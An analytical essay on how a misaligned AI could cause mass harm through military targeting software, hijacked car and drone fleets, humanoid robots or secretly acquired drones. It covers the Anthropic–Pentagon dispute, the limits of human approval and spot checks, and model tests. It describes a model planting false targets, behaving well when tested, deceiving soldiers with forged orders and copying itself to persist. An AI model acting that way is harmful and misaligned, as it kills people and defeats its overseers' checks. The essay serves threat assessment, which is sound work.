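According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, a general-purpose model from the AI company Anthropic, since 2024. A version for national security users, Claude Gov, followed in March 2025. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use it to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and carry out cyberattacks. Military analysts used Claude through Maven, command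 software from the data company Palantir, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

A model can affect an attack at several points before anyone fires. It can summarise intercepted messages and drone footage, so that an analyst has much less to review. It can pick possible targets out of that material and rank them, compare plans for hitting them, and match each target with a drone that has the range to reach it. A person usually approves the attack near the end of this process. By then the model's output may have determined what that person sees, including which targets were left out.

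The US military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the 2026 war with Iran and said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Leaving the final decisions to humans is a safeguard only if they know enough to disagree with the software.

Many military users have much less capable tools. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who couldn't build AI agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, or connect it to an inbox. With a private Claude subscription at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. A model that only answers questions can't send orders to a drone, though its answers can mislead people.

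### What a person's approval is worth

A person who approves attacks is a safeguard only if they could realistically say no, which requires enough time and a source of information other than the AI.

*Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study by CSET, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven so that about 20 people could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people shared the work equally, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. That may be plenty of time to assess a tank in an open field, but it is very little to assess a house that may have a family in it.

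Approval may have been even faster in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One intelligence officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man, although the army knew that Lavender was wrong about a tenth of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and Lavender was not a frontier model. But if the account is right, human approval of each strike did almost nothing to catch the system's mistakes.

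People also stop checking a machine that is usually right. Scharre, the defence analyst who argued against *Slaughterbots*, discussed this problem in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, citing fatal crashes in which drivers had trusted Tesla's Autopilot too much. A misaligned AI could exploit this habit by giving excellent advice for years.

Thorough checks on a random sample of targets would probably work better than a quick look at all of them. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 targets a day and deliberately makes ten of them wrong. Officers thoroughly investigate a random 5 per cent of the list, using evidence that the model hasn't touched. They have a 60 per cent chance of finding none of the false targets on the first day, but only a 3 per cent chance of finding none in a week. They might take the first few they find for ordinary errors, since models make many of those. Spot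 checks would still make a long campaign of false targets hard to hide, but they would do much less to stop one that lasted a single day.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two that had always been in its military terms, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

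Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't anticipate. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch if it wanted a supplier without Anthropic's limits.

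The Pentagon's main objection was that a supplier should have no veto over what soldiers may lawfully do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to either limit. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military can't make plans that depend on a crucial supplier if that supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

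Michael's other complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

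On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products endanger national security, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

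Different courts considered the two designations and reached opposite results. On 27 August the district court in California set one aside. It ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, but agreed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, two to one. The majority held that the 2018 law behind it covers any supplier that can manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the supplier's motives. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges also pointed to occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered sabotage and deception, not a company that openly states its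 conditions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

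OpenAI announced its own deal hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI said it had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", but that the contract bars the Pentagon from using them to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. It also said the models would run only in the cloud, not on board weapons. According to Axios, Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" for its model, Grok. In September Michael said that soldiers using Maven preferred the new versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both.

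OpenAI's limit is weaker than Anthropic's because it depends on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change. Keeping the model in the cloud rules out autonomous weapons that run it on board, but the model can still choose targets for drones from a data centre.

Anthropic's limits would not have done much to stop a misaligned Claude either. They were promises by the Pentagon about how it would use the model. The district court found that Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically, see what soldiers asked Claude, or change or shut down a model that the Pentagon had installed. If Claude had started to pursue its own goals, Anthropic would have had trouble noticing. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which implies that its replacements could go wrong in the same way.

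### Would competition for speed push people out?

Those who expect armed forces to hand over command usually argue that software reacts faster than people. In the Rodriguez interview, Scharre starts with air defences that warships have had since the 1980s. Once a crew activates them, they detect and shoot down missiles automatically, because several may arrive from different directions, too quickly for a person to judge each one. Armed forces have rarely used these automatic modes in combat. In 2003, American Patriot air defences shot down friendly aircraft.

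Scharre expects this kind of fighting to spread gradually from air defence to whole fronts. Thousands of drones on each side would find targets and adapt to one another. Commanders could watch and change the general instructions, but they couldn't intervene in time to affect a particular attack. An army that insisted on human approval might lose to a faster one that didn't, even if the faster army made worse decisions.

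He compares the danger to flash crashes, in which trading programs react to one another so quickly that share prices collapse before people can step in. A stock exchange can halt trading, but two armies at war have no equivalent authority to stop their machines, which could escalate a fight that neither government wanted. Such a "flash war" doesn't require a misaligned AI, but people used to battles they can't follow would find it harder to notice that one side's AI had begun to fight for itself.

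Scharre thinks the shift will take several decades. Most drones in Ukraine have human pilots and don't cooperate with each other, armies tend to be conservative, and some problems are still hard for AI. Senior American officers also want people to stay in control. Scharre expects battlefield results to decide the matter, and armies often can't tell what works until they fight.

His own reasoning gives grounds for expecting faster change, because Russia and Ukraine are finding out now. Russia already sends out V2U drones that appear to choose their own targets. An army can also hand over target selection without buying new machines, by changing who presses a button in its command software. The Pentagon needed only months to put new models on Maven. And if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that leaders facing defeat will accept a real risk of losing control, a war that is going badly could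 lead them to give an AI command of weapons, even if decades of peacetime planning would not.

In most drone attacks, however, there is still time for a person to approve the launch. At Ukraine's June rate of about 625 FPV launches an hour, 11 people working at once could approve every launch, even if each approval took a minute. Human approval becomes impractical when a drone has to stop another drone or a missile within seconds, or when jamming cuts the link to the person who would approve. Militaries seem likely to automate those cases well before Scharre's decades have passed. For attacks on buildings, parked vehicles or people who aren't moving, commanders would give up control mainly to save labour, and they could decide not to.

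### The rules in force

American policy does not require a person to approve every attack. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might satisfy that by deciding where and when to switch on an autonomous weapon. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before soldiers receive them, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Scharre confirmed in 2025 that officers say they want to keep humans "in the loop", but that this is not official policy.

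The exception in OpenAI's contract is therefore narrower than it sounds. Its ban applies only where policy requires human control, so it has little effect if the policy asks for "appropriate" judgement and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

International law on armed conflict already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, whether or not they involve AI, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The November 2026 conference in Geneva only extended the experts' work to 2028. The talks proceed by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

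Even if a treaty is adopted, it might not address the danger from command software, because the experts' draft covers only weapons that can attack without an operator's intervention. If a model picks the target and an officer approves it after 20 seconds, an operator has intervened, at least on paper. Rules for this case would have to specify how much time and independent information the officer needs, and checking that officers get them would be much harder than checking whether a weapon has a radio link.

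### How models behave as simulated commanders

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how the language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 choose targets in 90 simulated crises, each lasting several turns. All three models attacked civilian objects in some simulations. Llama chose an average of about 3.5 civilian strikes per simulation, while Gemini chose 0.9. The models also tolerated more harm to civilians in later turns, so a short test could make a model look more restrained than it would be in a long war.

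In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen and colleagues (2025) instead asked seven models for advice in about 400 scenarios written by experts. Gemini 1.5 Pro and two open-weight models recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Models also often recommended milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain in comparable situations. An army could use such a model for a long time without noticing the bias, because each piece of advice might look reasonable by itself.

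All these models are now old, and the crises were text exercises in which nobody could die. The results are evidence of poor or uneven judgement, but they reveal little about hidden goals, because a misaligned model with the goal of gaining command would have good reason to behave well in a simulation. Official tests have the same problem. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new version of Claude with prompts that resembled real work before approving it. Such tests should catch a careless model, but a misaligned one could easily pass if it can tell when it is being tested.

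Evidence from outside the simulations is more troubling. After the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, an army that plans to run many copies of one model should not assume that each copy will act alone, even though those agents weren't commanding soldiers and apparently had no wish to hurt anyone.

### What a misaligned model would need

A model that summarises intelligence for one headquarters can cause a terrible mistake there, but it can't direct an army. To do that, it would need authority over many units. It would have that authority if it ran command software that assigns targets across a whole front, or the software the Pentagon is developing to direct mixed fleets of drones.

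Using several companies' models would make this harder. Michael said in September that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model. He was worried about falling behind as other companies improved, but using several models also helps against misalignment. If one model fabricates a target, another can check the evidence, unless both have learned the same bad behavior or they cooperate. The benefit disappears if each model alone controls its own part of the army.

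The model's orders would also have to look legitimate. During a war, it could mix false targets in with real ones. If an AI diverted 1 per cent of the roughly 15,000 FPV drones that Ukraine launched each day in June, and needed two or three for each casualty, it would kill or wound 50 to 75 people a day, or about 1,500 to 2,300 in a month. Ukrainian crews film their strikes, so investigators would probably trace the pattern soon. Diverting half the drones would do far more damage but would be obvious within hours.

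Much larger attacks would therefore depend on people carrying out orders that they had reason to question. Soldiers sometimes refuse such orders, as members of the KGB's Alpha unit did in August 1991 when they were told to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. But soldiers have also committed many massacres under orders, and the people receiving an AI's orders might not know that an AI had sent them. An order could carry a general's name and come with false evidence that the enemy had occupied the target district.

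Drone warfare gives soldiers fewer chances to discover the deception. A crew that loads a drone 15 kilometres from its target sees who it hits only if somebody shows them the video. Automation also removes some of the people who might refuse. An infantry commander who wants to attack a town needs hundreds of soldiers to obey, whereas an AI with drones that fly themselves might need only the people who charge, arm and launch them. An attack on the crews' own country's cities would be the hardest to disguise, because crews have families there whom they could phone.

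Once people understood what was happening, they could disconnect the model, but this might take time. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal on 6 March 2026 and allowed 180 days. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, and reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools came only in early October. Officials were replacing Claude in an orderly way, and could have cut it off much faster if it had been attacking people. But an army that suddenly lost the software it used to find targets and direct its drones would be in serious trouble if it was also fighting a human enemy, so its commanders might keep a suspect system running while they looked for proof.

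## Could civilian robots, delivery drones and self-driving cars be used as weapons?

Cars would probably be the most dangerous civilian machines for an AI to take over, because they are heavy and fast and already drive among people. Most civilian drones are light, factory robots can't leave the factory, and humanoid robots are still few and clumsy.

### Self-driving taxis

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports that it had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. The current cars are spread over more than a dozen metropolitan areas. Bloomberg estimates that more than 1,200 are in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles, according to Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide each had roughly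 a thousand cars or more by early 2026.

A Waymo car drives itself using onboard computers. The company says its remote staff send guidance to cars that get stuck but don't steer them. Waymo can also give a car a new destination, send it new software or take it out of service. An intruder who could only change destinations might cause a severe traffic jam, but the cars would still brake for pedestrians. The intruder would have to alter the driving software to make the cars run people over.

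Self-driving cars in the same fleet can fail together. More than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped at about the same time in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, and some passengers were stuck inside for up to 90 minutes, according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026). The cause was still unclear more than a week later. The incident is weak evidence that somebody could make 100 taxis attack, because engineers design these cars to stop when something goes wrong. But a mass stoppage could lead to deaths by blocking ambulances and fire engines.

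Ordinary obstacles also stop driverless cars. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks. Some ran out of charge, and one caught fire after driving over a lit firework (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expands, its cars keep meeting situations its software isn't prepared for.

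Waymo suspended its San Francisco service on 18 November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets*, 2026). State regulators had barred its cars from California's freeways a day earlier (Focal News, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets*, 2026). Withdrawing a fleet is therefore a safeguard already in use. It would fail if an AI had locked Waymo's staff out of their own systems, and the police would then have to block roads and disable cars one at a time.

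### Cars that receive updates by radio

Privately owned cars far outnumber driverless taxis. Tesla had delivered nearly nine million cars by the end of 2025, according to its published figures, and it can change the software in most of them over the internet. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars in the United States over a weakness in their driver assistance, and corrected the software remotely. Anyone who controlled that update system could reach more vehicles than all the driverless taxi companies have combined. Many of the cars have the cameras and computers to drive themselves, so an attacker might not need a person in the driver's seat.

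Researchers have shown that outsiders can interfere with a moving car. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek disabled a Jeep's transmission from miles away while a *Wired* journalist, who had agreed to the test, was driving it on a motorway. Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A year later, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent remotely applied a Tesla's brakes, and Tesla sent out a fix within ten days. In 2024 Sam Curry and colleagues found a flaw that would have let them locate, unlock and start millions of Kias, but not steer or brake them.

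To drive many cars into people at once, an attacker would need deep control of all of them, which none of these researchers demonstrated. The Jeep and Tesla demonstrations each involved a single car that the researchers had studied for a long time, and the Kia flaw affected many cars but gave little control over any of them. An outsider might gain deep control of many cars by corrupting a carmaker's software updates, and an AI that already helped write the carmaker's software would find this easier.

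Several obstacles remain even then. Carmakers usually send an update to a small group of cars first, so engineers would notice a malicious change that took effect immediately. One with a delay could spread further, but engineers would have longer to find it. Anyone in the driver's seat can brake and steer, and in most cars the brakes can overcome the motor. Parked cars are often in garages or blocked in by other cars. Somebody also has to plug a car in to recharge it, so an attack would be limited to the charge the cars started with.

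### How many people could each vehicle kill?

Attackers have killed dozens of people by driving a single vehicle into a crowd. In July 2016 a man drove a 19-tonne lorry along the seafront in Nice, killing 86 people in about five minutes. A car killed 35 people at a sports centre in Zhuhai, China, in November 2024, and a pickup truck killed 14 in New Orleans on 1 January 2025. A lorry killed 12 people at a Berlin Christmas market in 2016, and German media reported that its automatic brakes had stopped it after about 80 metres. A hostile AI would have to disable such brakes in every vehicle it used.

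Multiplying these tolls by the size of a fleet would overstate how many people the fleet could kill. If each of the 1,200 Waymo cars around San Francisco killed as many people as the vehicles in New Orleans or Zhuhai, between 17,000 and 42,000 would die. But those attackers picked a crowd in advance and took it by surprise, and people remember their attacks because they were unusually deadly. The San Francisco area doesn't have 1,200 such crowds on an ordinary day. Most cars would be on streets with a few pedestrians, or in traffic, where they would hit other cars.

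People would also take shelter in buildings within minutes, and cars can't climb stairs. Within an hour, nearly everyone would have heard a warning to stay away from roads. Wrecked cars would block the streets for the others. Later cars would therefore kill fewer people than the first ones, so multiplying the first car's death toll by the number of cars would overestimate the total.

If half of Waymo's 4,000 cars were on the road and each killed one or two people before it crashed or got stuck, the fleet would kill 2,000 to 4,000 people. That would be among the worst massacres in modern history. This is a rough estimate, and nobody has the data to check the assumed number of deaths per car.

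The same method is even less certain for nine million Teslas. If one car in a hundred killed one person, 90,000 people would die, a city-scale death toll, though spread over several continents. To kill a million people, one car in nine would have to kill someone, mostly within the first hour or two. This seems very unlikely because many cars are shut in, have a driver at the wheel or are nowhere near a pedestrian. The attack would also be hard to repeat, since owners would disable their cars.

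### Delivery drones, consumer drones and farm drones

Drone delivery companies advertise how many packages they have delivered but rarely how many drones they have. Zipline, an American company, had made more than two million deliveries by early 2026. Delivery drones usually carry a few kilograms at most. A falling drone could kill someone, but killing several people with one would be difficult without explosives. Operators supervise flights from control centres and can ground the drones, as Amazon did in part of Arizona in October 2025 after two of its drones hit a crane.

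Consumer drones are much more common. The US Federal Aviation Administration had about 800,000 drones on its register in 2025, and DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market, has sold millions worldwide. Many weigh less than a kilogram. DJI can change how its drones behave through software. In January 2025, it removed the automatic block that kept them out of many restricted areas in the United States. But most of these drones are switched off and stored indoors, and DJI can't charge them or carry them outside.

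Farm drones are heavier than camera drones and can lift tens of kilograms, so they could do more damage if they fell or flew into people. DJI estimated that about 400,000 of its farm drones were in use worldwide at the end of 2024. But with a full load they typically fly for only about ten minutes before a crew has to change the battery and refill the tank, and most work over fields, far from crowds.

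Ukraine's soldiers routinely arm consumer drones, but they have explosives and workshops. A remote intruder would have only the drones.

### Factory robots

About five million industrial robots were at work in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association. Most are mechanical arms bolted to the floor, so people can avoid them by staying out of reach. They can kill a worker within reach, and government records attribute 41 deaths to robots in American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. But they usually stand behind fences or sensors that stop them when somebody comes close, and workers have emergency buttons that cut the power.

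Mobile robots are more flexible but usually slow. Companies bought 117,500 robots for transport and logistics in 2025, according to another IFR release, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). Many of these carry goods around warehouses and stop when they detect an obstacle. An intruder could use them to injure staff or wreck a building, but the robots would have trouble getting over a kerb. Both kinds of robot would be much more useful to a hostile AI for making and moving things than for attacking people.

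### How many humanoid robots are there?

Nobody has a reliable count of humanoid robots. For the first half of 2026, the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipped, while another firm counted 19,100 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). IDC's figure was nearly 25,000 (Gasgoo, *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1*, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). Counterpoint estimates that companies shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter (DIGITIMES, *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊*, 2026).

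The counts may differ partly because people define humanoids differently. IFR counted about 7,000 sales in 2025, but only of commercial and professional robots taller than 140 centimetres, which excludes Unitree's G1, a popular Chinese model about 130 centimetres tall. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that Unitree and its rival AgiBot each sold more than 5,000 humanoids that year. Even by the highest counts, the world probably has around 100,000 humanoids at most.

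Few humanoid robots do heavy work. In the first half of 2026, more than 60 per cent went into entertainment, research, teaching and data collection, 13 per cent into manufacturing and 5 per cent into logistics, according to Counterpoint figures in 杨 (2026), *2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. The IFR adds that most current uses are specialised and often need a person to control the robot remotely.

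### What humanoid robots can do

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that robots succeed in only 12 per cent of household tasks. The figure comes from BEHAVIOR, a simulated test in which a two-armed robot on wheels has to complete long chores. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* notes that the best method succeeded 89.4 per cent of the time on a simpler simulated test.

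The 12 per cent figure is already out of date. In November 2026, *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reported full success in 454 of 1,000 attempts, with at least one success on 88 of the 100 tasks. The test had also become harder. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that the new edition has twice as many tasks, and that the time limit fell from 2 to 1.5 times the length of the average human demonstration. However, developers could train their robots on 200 human demonstrations of each task. An AI taking over a city's robots would need them to do many things that nobody had demonstrated.

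Robots did much worse on another test. *PAIR* (2026) tested six robot models on chores in a smart home, and none completed a chore in 120 attempts. The chores averaged 9.9 steps, and even a robot that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time finishes ten steps in a row only 35 per cent of the time. These models were far less reliable than that, and put an object where it belonged in only 1.2 per cent of cases.

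*Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), by the team that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR contest, describes what goes wrong in more detail. Its simulated robot often failed to pick things up or let go of them, did steps in the wrong order, and sometimes began to fall backwards when it squatted. The team didn't find that long tasks were inherently impossible, which suggests that better hands and better recovery from mistakes would help a great deal.

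Hitting somebody takes less skill than tidying a kitchen, so these tests understate what a humanoid could do to a person standing next to it. They better indicate whether it could open a locked door, follow someone through an unfamiliar building or load a drone. A G1 weighs about 35 kilograms and runs for about two hours on a charge. Most adults could push it over or walk away from it.

### Could somebody hijack humanoid robots?

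These robots have had poor security. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a flaw in several Unitree models that let an attacker take full control of one robot and spread the attack wirelessly to others nearby, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot. In a talk listed by CCC, a German association of hackers, three researchers reported that a flaw in Unitree's online services let them take over any G1 connected to the internet.

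At a security conference in Shanghai in late 2025, researchers took control of a G1 robot and made it hit a mannequin on the head, according to Activant Capital's *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026). The mannequin couldn't move or fight back, so the demonstration tested the robot's security but not how well it would fight.

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) shows how a robot could be used to attack other computer systems. Researchers installed an AI agent on a G1 humanoid, and the agent mapped the manufacturer's online systems and prepared to exploit them. A hijacked robot could therefore help an AI reach the systems that control other robots. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, advises businesses to plan how they would keep operating if they had to take a whole fleet offline.

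Unitree and AgiBot make about three quarters of the humanoids shipped, so an AI could reach most of them by getting into just two companies' systems. It would still gain very little today. Counterpoint's figure of 38,000 robots is less than half the number of people in Russia's drone forces (87,000), and nearly all of those people can change a battery, drive a van and find out why a drone won't start.

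Humanoids would matter more to a hostile AI if they could do that kind of work reliably in places where they hadn't practised, and if they could charge and repair one another. They could then do the physical work that a remote intruder can't. There would also have to be far more of them, which depends on how fast factories can expand.

Household robots could become a direct danger if tens of millions of families kept strong, capable ones at home. People can escape cars and most drones by going indoors, but a household robot would already be inside, perhaps while its owners were asleep. Families could reduce that danger by buying robots too weak to hurt an adult, or by fitting them with a battery cut-off switch that no software can override.

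## Could an AI acquire armed drones in secret?

An AI that could not take control of an army's drones could try to acquire its own. There is no public sign that any AI has tried, so the best evidence comes from armed groups and spy agencies, which had human members to do the work. Armed groups have obtained drones fairly easily, but none is known to have secretly collected enough to kill on the scale of a city.

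### Armed groups with drones

Islamic State, the jihadist group that held large parts of Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s, first killed with a drone in October 2016 (Rassler, 2018, *The Islamic State and Drones*). By spring 2017 it was carrying out 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month. The drones killed few people, but an American general recalled a 24-hour period when 70 of them nearly stopped an Iraqi advance, because the troops could only fire back with small arms.

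Islamic State had no state sponsor, but it governed cities and ran its own workshops. Rassler thinks it had planned its drone campaign for at least a year. The campaign shrank as enemies retook the group's territory, and in September 2017 there were only seven reported sightings of its drones.

In the January 2018 attack that Scharre cited in the *Slaughterbots* debate, somebody sent 13 drones against two Russian bases in Syria from as far as 100 kilometres away. Russia's defence ministry said its forces shot down seven and disabled the other six electronically, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Russia also said that none had hit its target and that another country had probably supplied the technology. No group claimed the attack, The Moscow Times reported. Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* instead reports 31 drones and millions of dollars in damage. He may have combined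 this attack with an earlier one on one of the bases at New Year.

The Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon have kept up much longer campaigns, with drones, parts and training from Iran. The Houthis also govern most of Yemen's people. Between late 2023 and 2025 they fired hundreds of drones and missiles at Israel and attacked more than 100 merchant ships, sinking four and killing at least eight sailors. An Israeli research centre estimated that Hezbollah had about 2,000 drones in 2021. One of its deadliest drone strikes, on an Israeli training base in October 2024, killed four soldiers and wounded about 60. Israel, the United States and their allies shot down most of the two groups' drones and bombed places where they stored or launched them.

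Mexican cartels have acquired armed drones without a state sponsor. Mexico's army counted five drone bombings in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first eight months of 2023. The cartels have plenty of money and control some rural areas, where they can work undisturbed. Most of their drones drop small bombs on rivals, police and villagers. The army has responded partly with jammers. It first acknowledged in August 2024 that cartel drones had killed soldiers. In Colombia, where armed groups also rely on cocaine money, a drone attack brought down a police helicopter in August 2025 and killed at least 12 officers.

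A few attacks have killed far more people. In October 2023, drones bombed a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, killing 89 people by the health ministry's count. Nobody claimed responsibility. In Sudan, a drone strike on a mosque in El Fasher killed more than 70 people in September 2025. The World Health Organization counted 114 people dead, including 63 children, after strikes on a kindergarten and a hospital in Kalogi that December. Sudan's government blamed both attacks on the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that held much of western Sudan. Several investigations have found that the United Arab Emirates armed the group, though the Emirates deny it. These attacks killed so many because they hit people gathered in one place, and none of them needed many drones.

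Most of these groups had little need to hide their drones, because they kept them in territory their enemies couldn't easily enter. Small groups without territory have achieved much less. In October 2025 Belgian police arrested three young people in Antwerp on suspicion of planning a drone attack on politicians, apparently before the suspects had a working weapon.

### Ukraine's and Israel's operations in June 2025

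Two states have secretly prepared larger drone attacks deep inside hostile countries. On 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service launched 117 FPV drones from inside Russia against bombers at four airfields. Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that preparation took 18 months. A husband and wife living in Russia prepared 150 drones there, and lorry drivers moved them without knowing what they were carrying. Experienced pilots, who had trained for months, flew the drones remotely.

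Ukraine claims it destroyed 41 aircraft (Security Service of Ukraine, *June 1, 2025*). American officials thought the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10 (Reuters, *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say*, 2025). Satellite images confirm 15 destroyed, and drone footage shows up to 23 (The Insider, *Operation Spiderweb*). If the true number is between 10 and 15, Ukraine used 8 to 12 drones for each aircraft it destroyed.

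Russia could have discovered the plan several times. One driver found the drones and phoned the husband, who talked him out of his suspicions. Another driver died when his cargo exploded. According to Janes, munitions exploding on the way prevented a strike on a fifth airbase, and this was probably the same accident.

Less than two weeks later, Israel attacked Iran partly from within. Ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials told ProPublica that about 70 commandos had opened fire with drones and missiles on air defences and missile launchers. A second group attacked the next day. All of them were Iranians or citizens of third countries. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had planned the attack for more than a year and trained them for about five months. JNS's *How the Mossad contrived to attack Iran from within*, which also relays Wall Street Journal reporting,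 describes a multi-year effort involving hundreds of drones.

An Israeli official claimed that the teams destroyed every air-defence battery they were assigned to hit, while Iranian media reported that the teams missed. Even on Israel's account, the teams mainly cleared the way for aircraft, which hit more than a thousand targets over 11 days.

Israel has also hidden a larger number of weapons, in the form of small explosives inside pagers used by Hezbollah. It detonated them in September 2024. According to Hezbollah, the blasts killed 30 fighters and 12 civilians and injured more than 3,500 people. A former Mossad director had started the plot in 2014, so a state can evidently hide thousands of tiny weapons, given ten years. But Hezbollah's own members carried the pagers and kept them charged, whereas an attacker with drones has to transport, charge and launch them itself.

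Spiderweb was tiny by the standards of open warfare. It used 117 drones, and in June 2026 Ukraine's crews at the front launched that many FPV drones every 11 minutes. If Spiderweb's drones had attacked people and needed two or three for each casualty, they would have killed or wounded 40 to 60, or more if they had surprised a dense crowd. At that rate, an attacker who wanted to kill or wound 10,000 people would need to launch 20,000 to 30,000 drones at once, 170 to 260 times as many as Spiderweb used.

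These two operations are also known because they worked. Spy agencies rarely publicise their failures, so the usual risk of discovery is probably higher than these cases suggest. Larger secret arsenals may exist, but nobody can count undiscovered ones.

### What an AI could and couldn't do alone

An AI could take over many of the jobs that Ukraine and Israel gave to planners, handlers and pilots. It could direct dozens of teams at once and pay them over the internet. But it might have trouble lasting 18 months. AI companies often replace their best models within months, so an AI would have to either copy itself elsewhere or rely on its successor sharing its goals.

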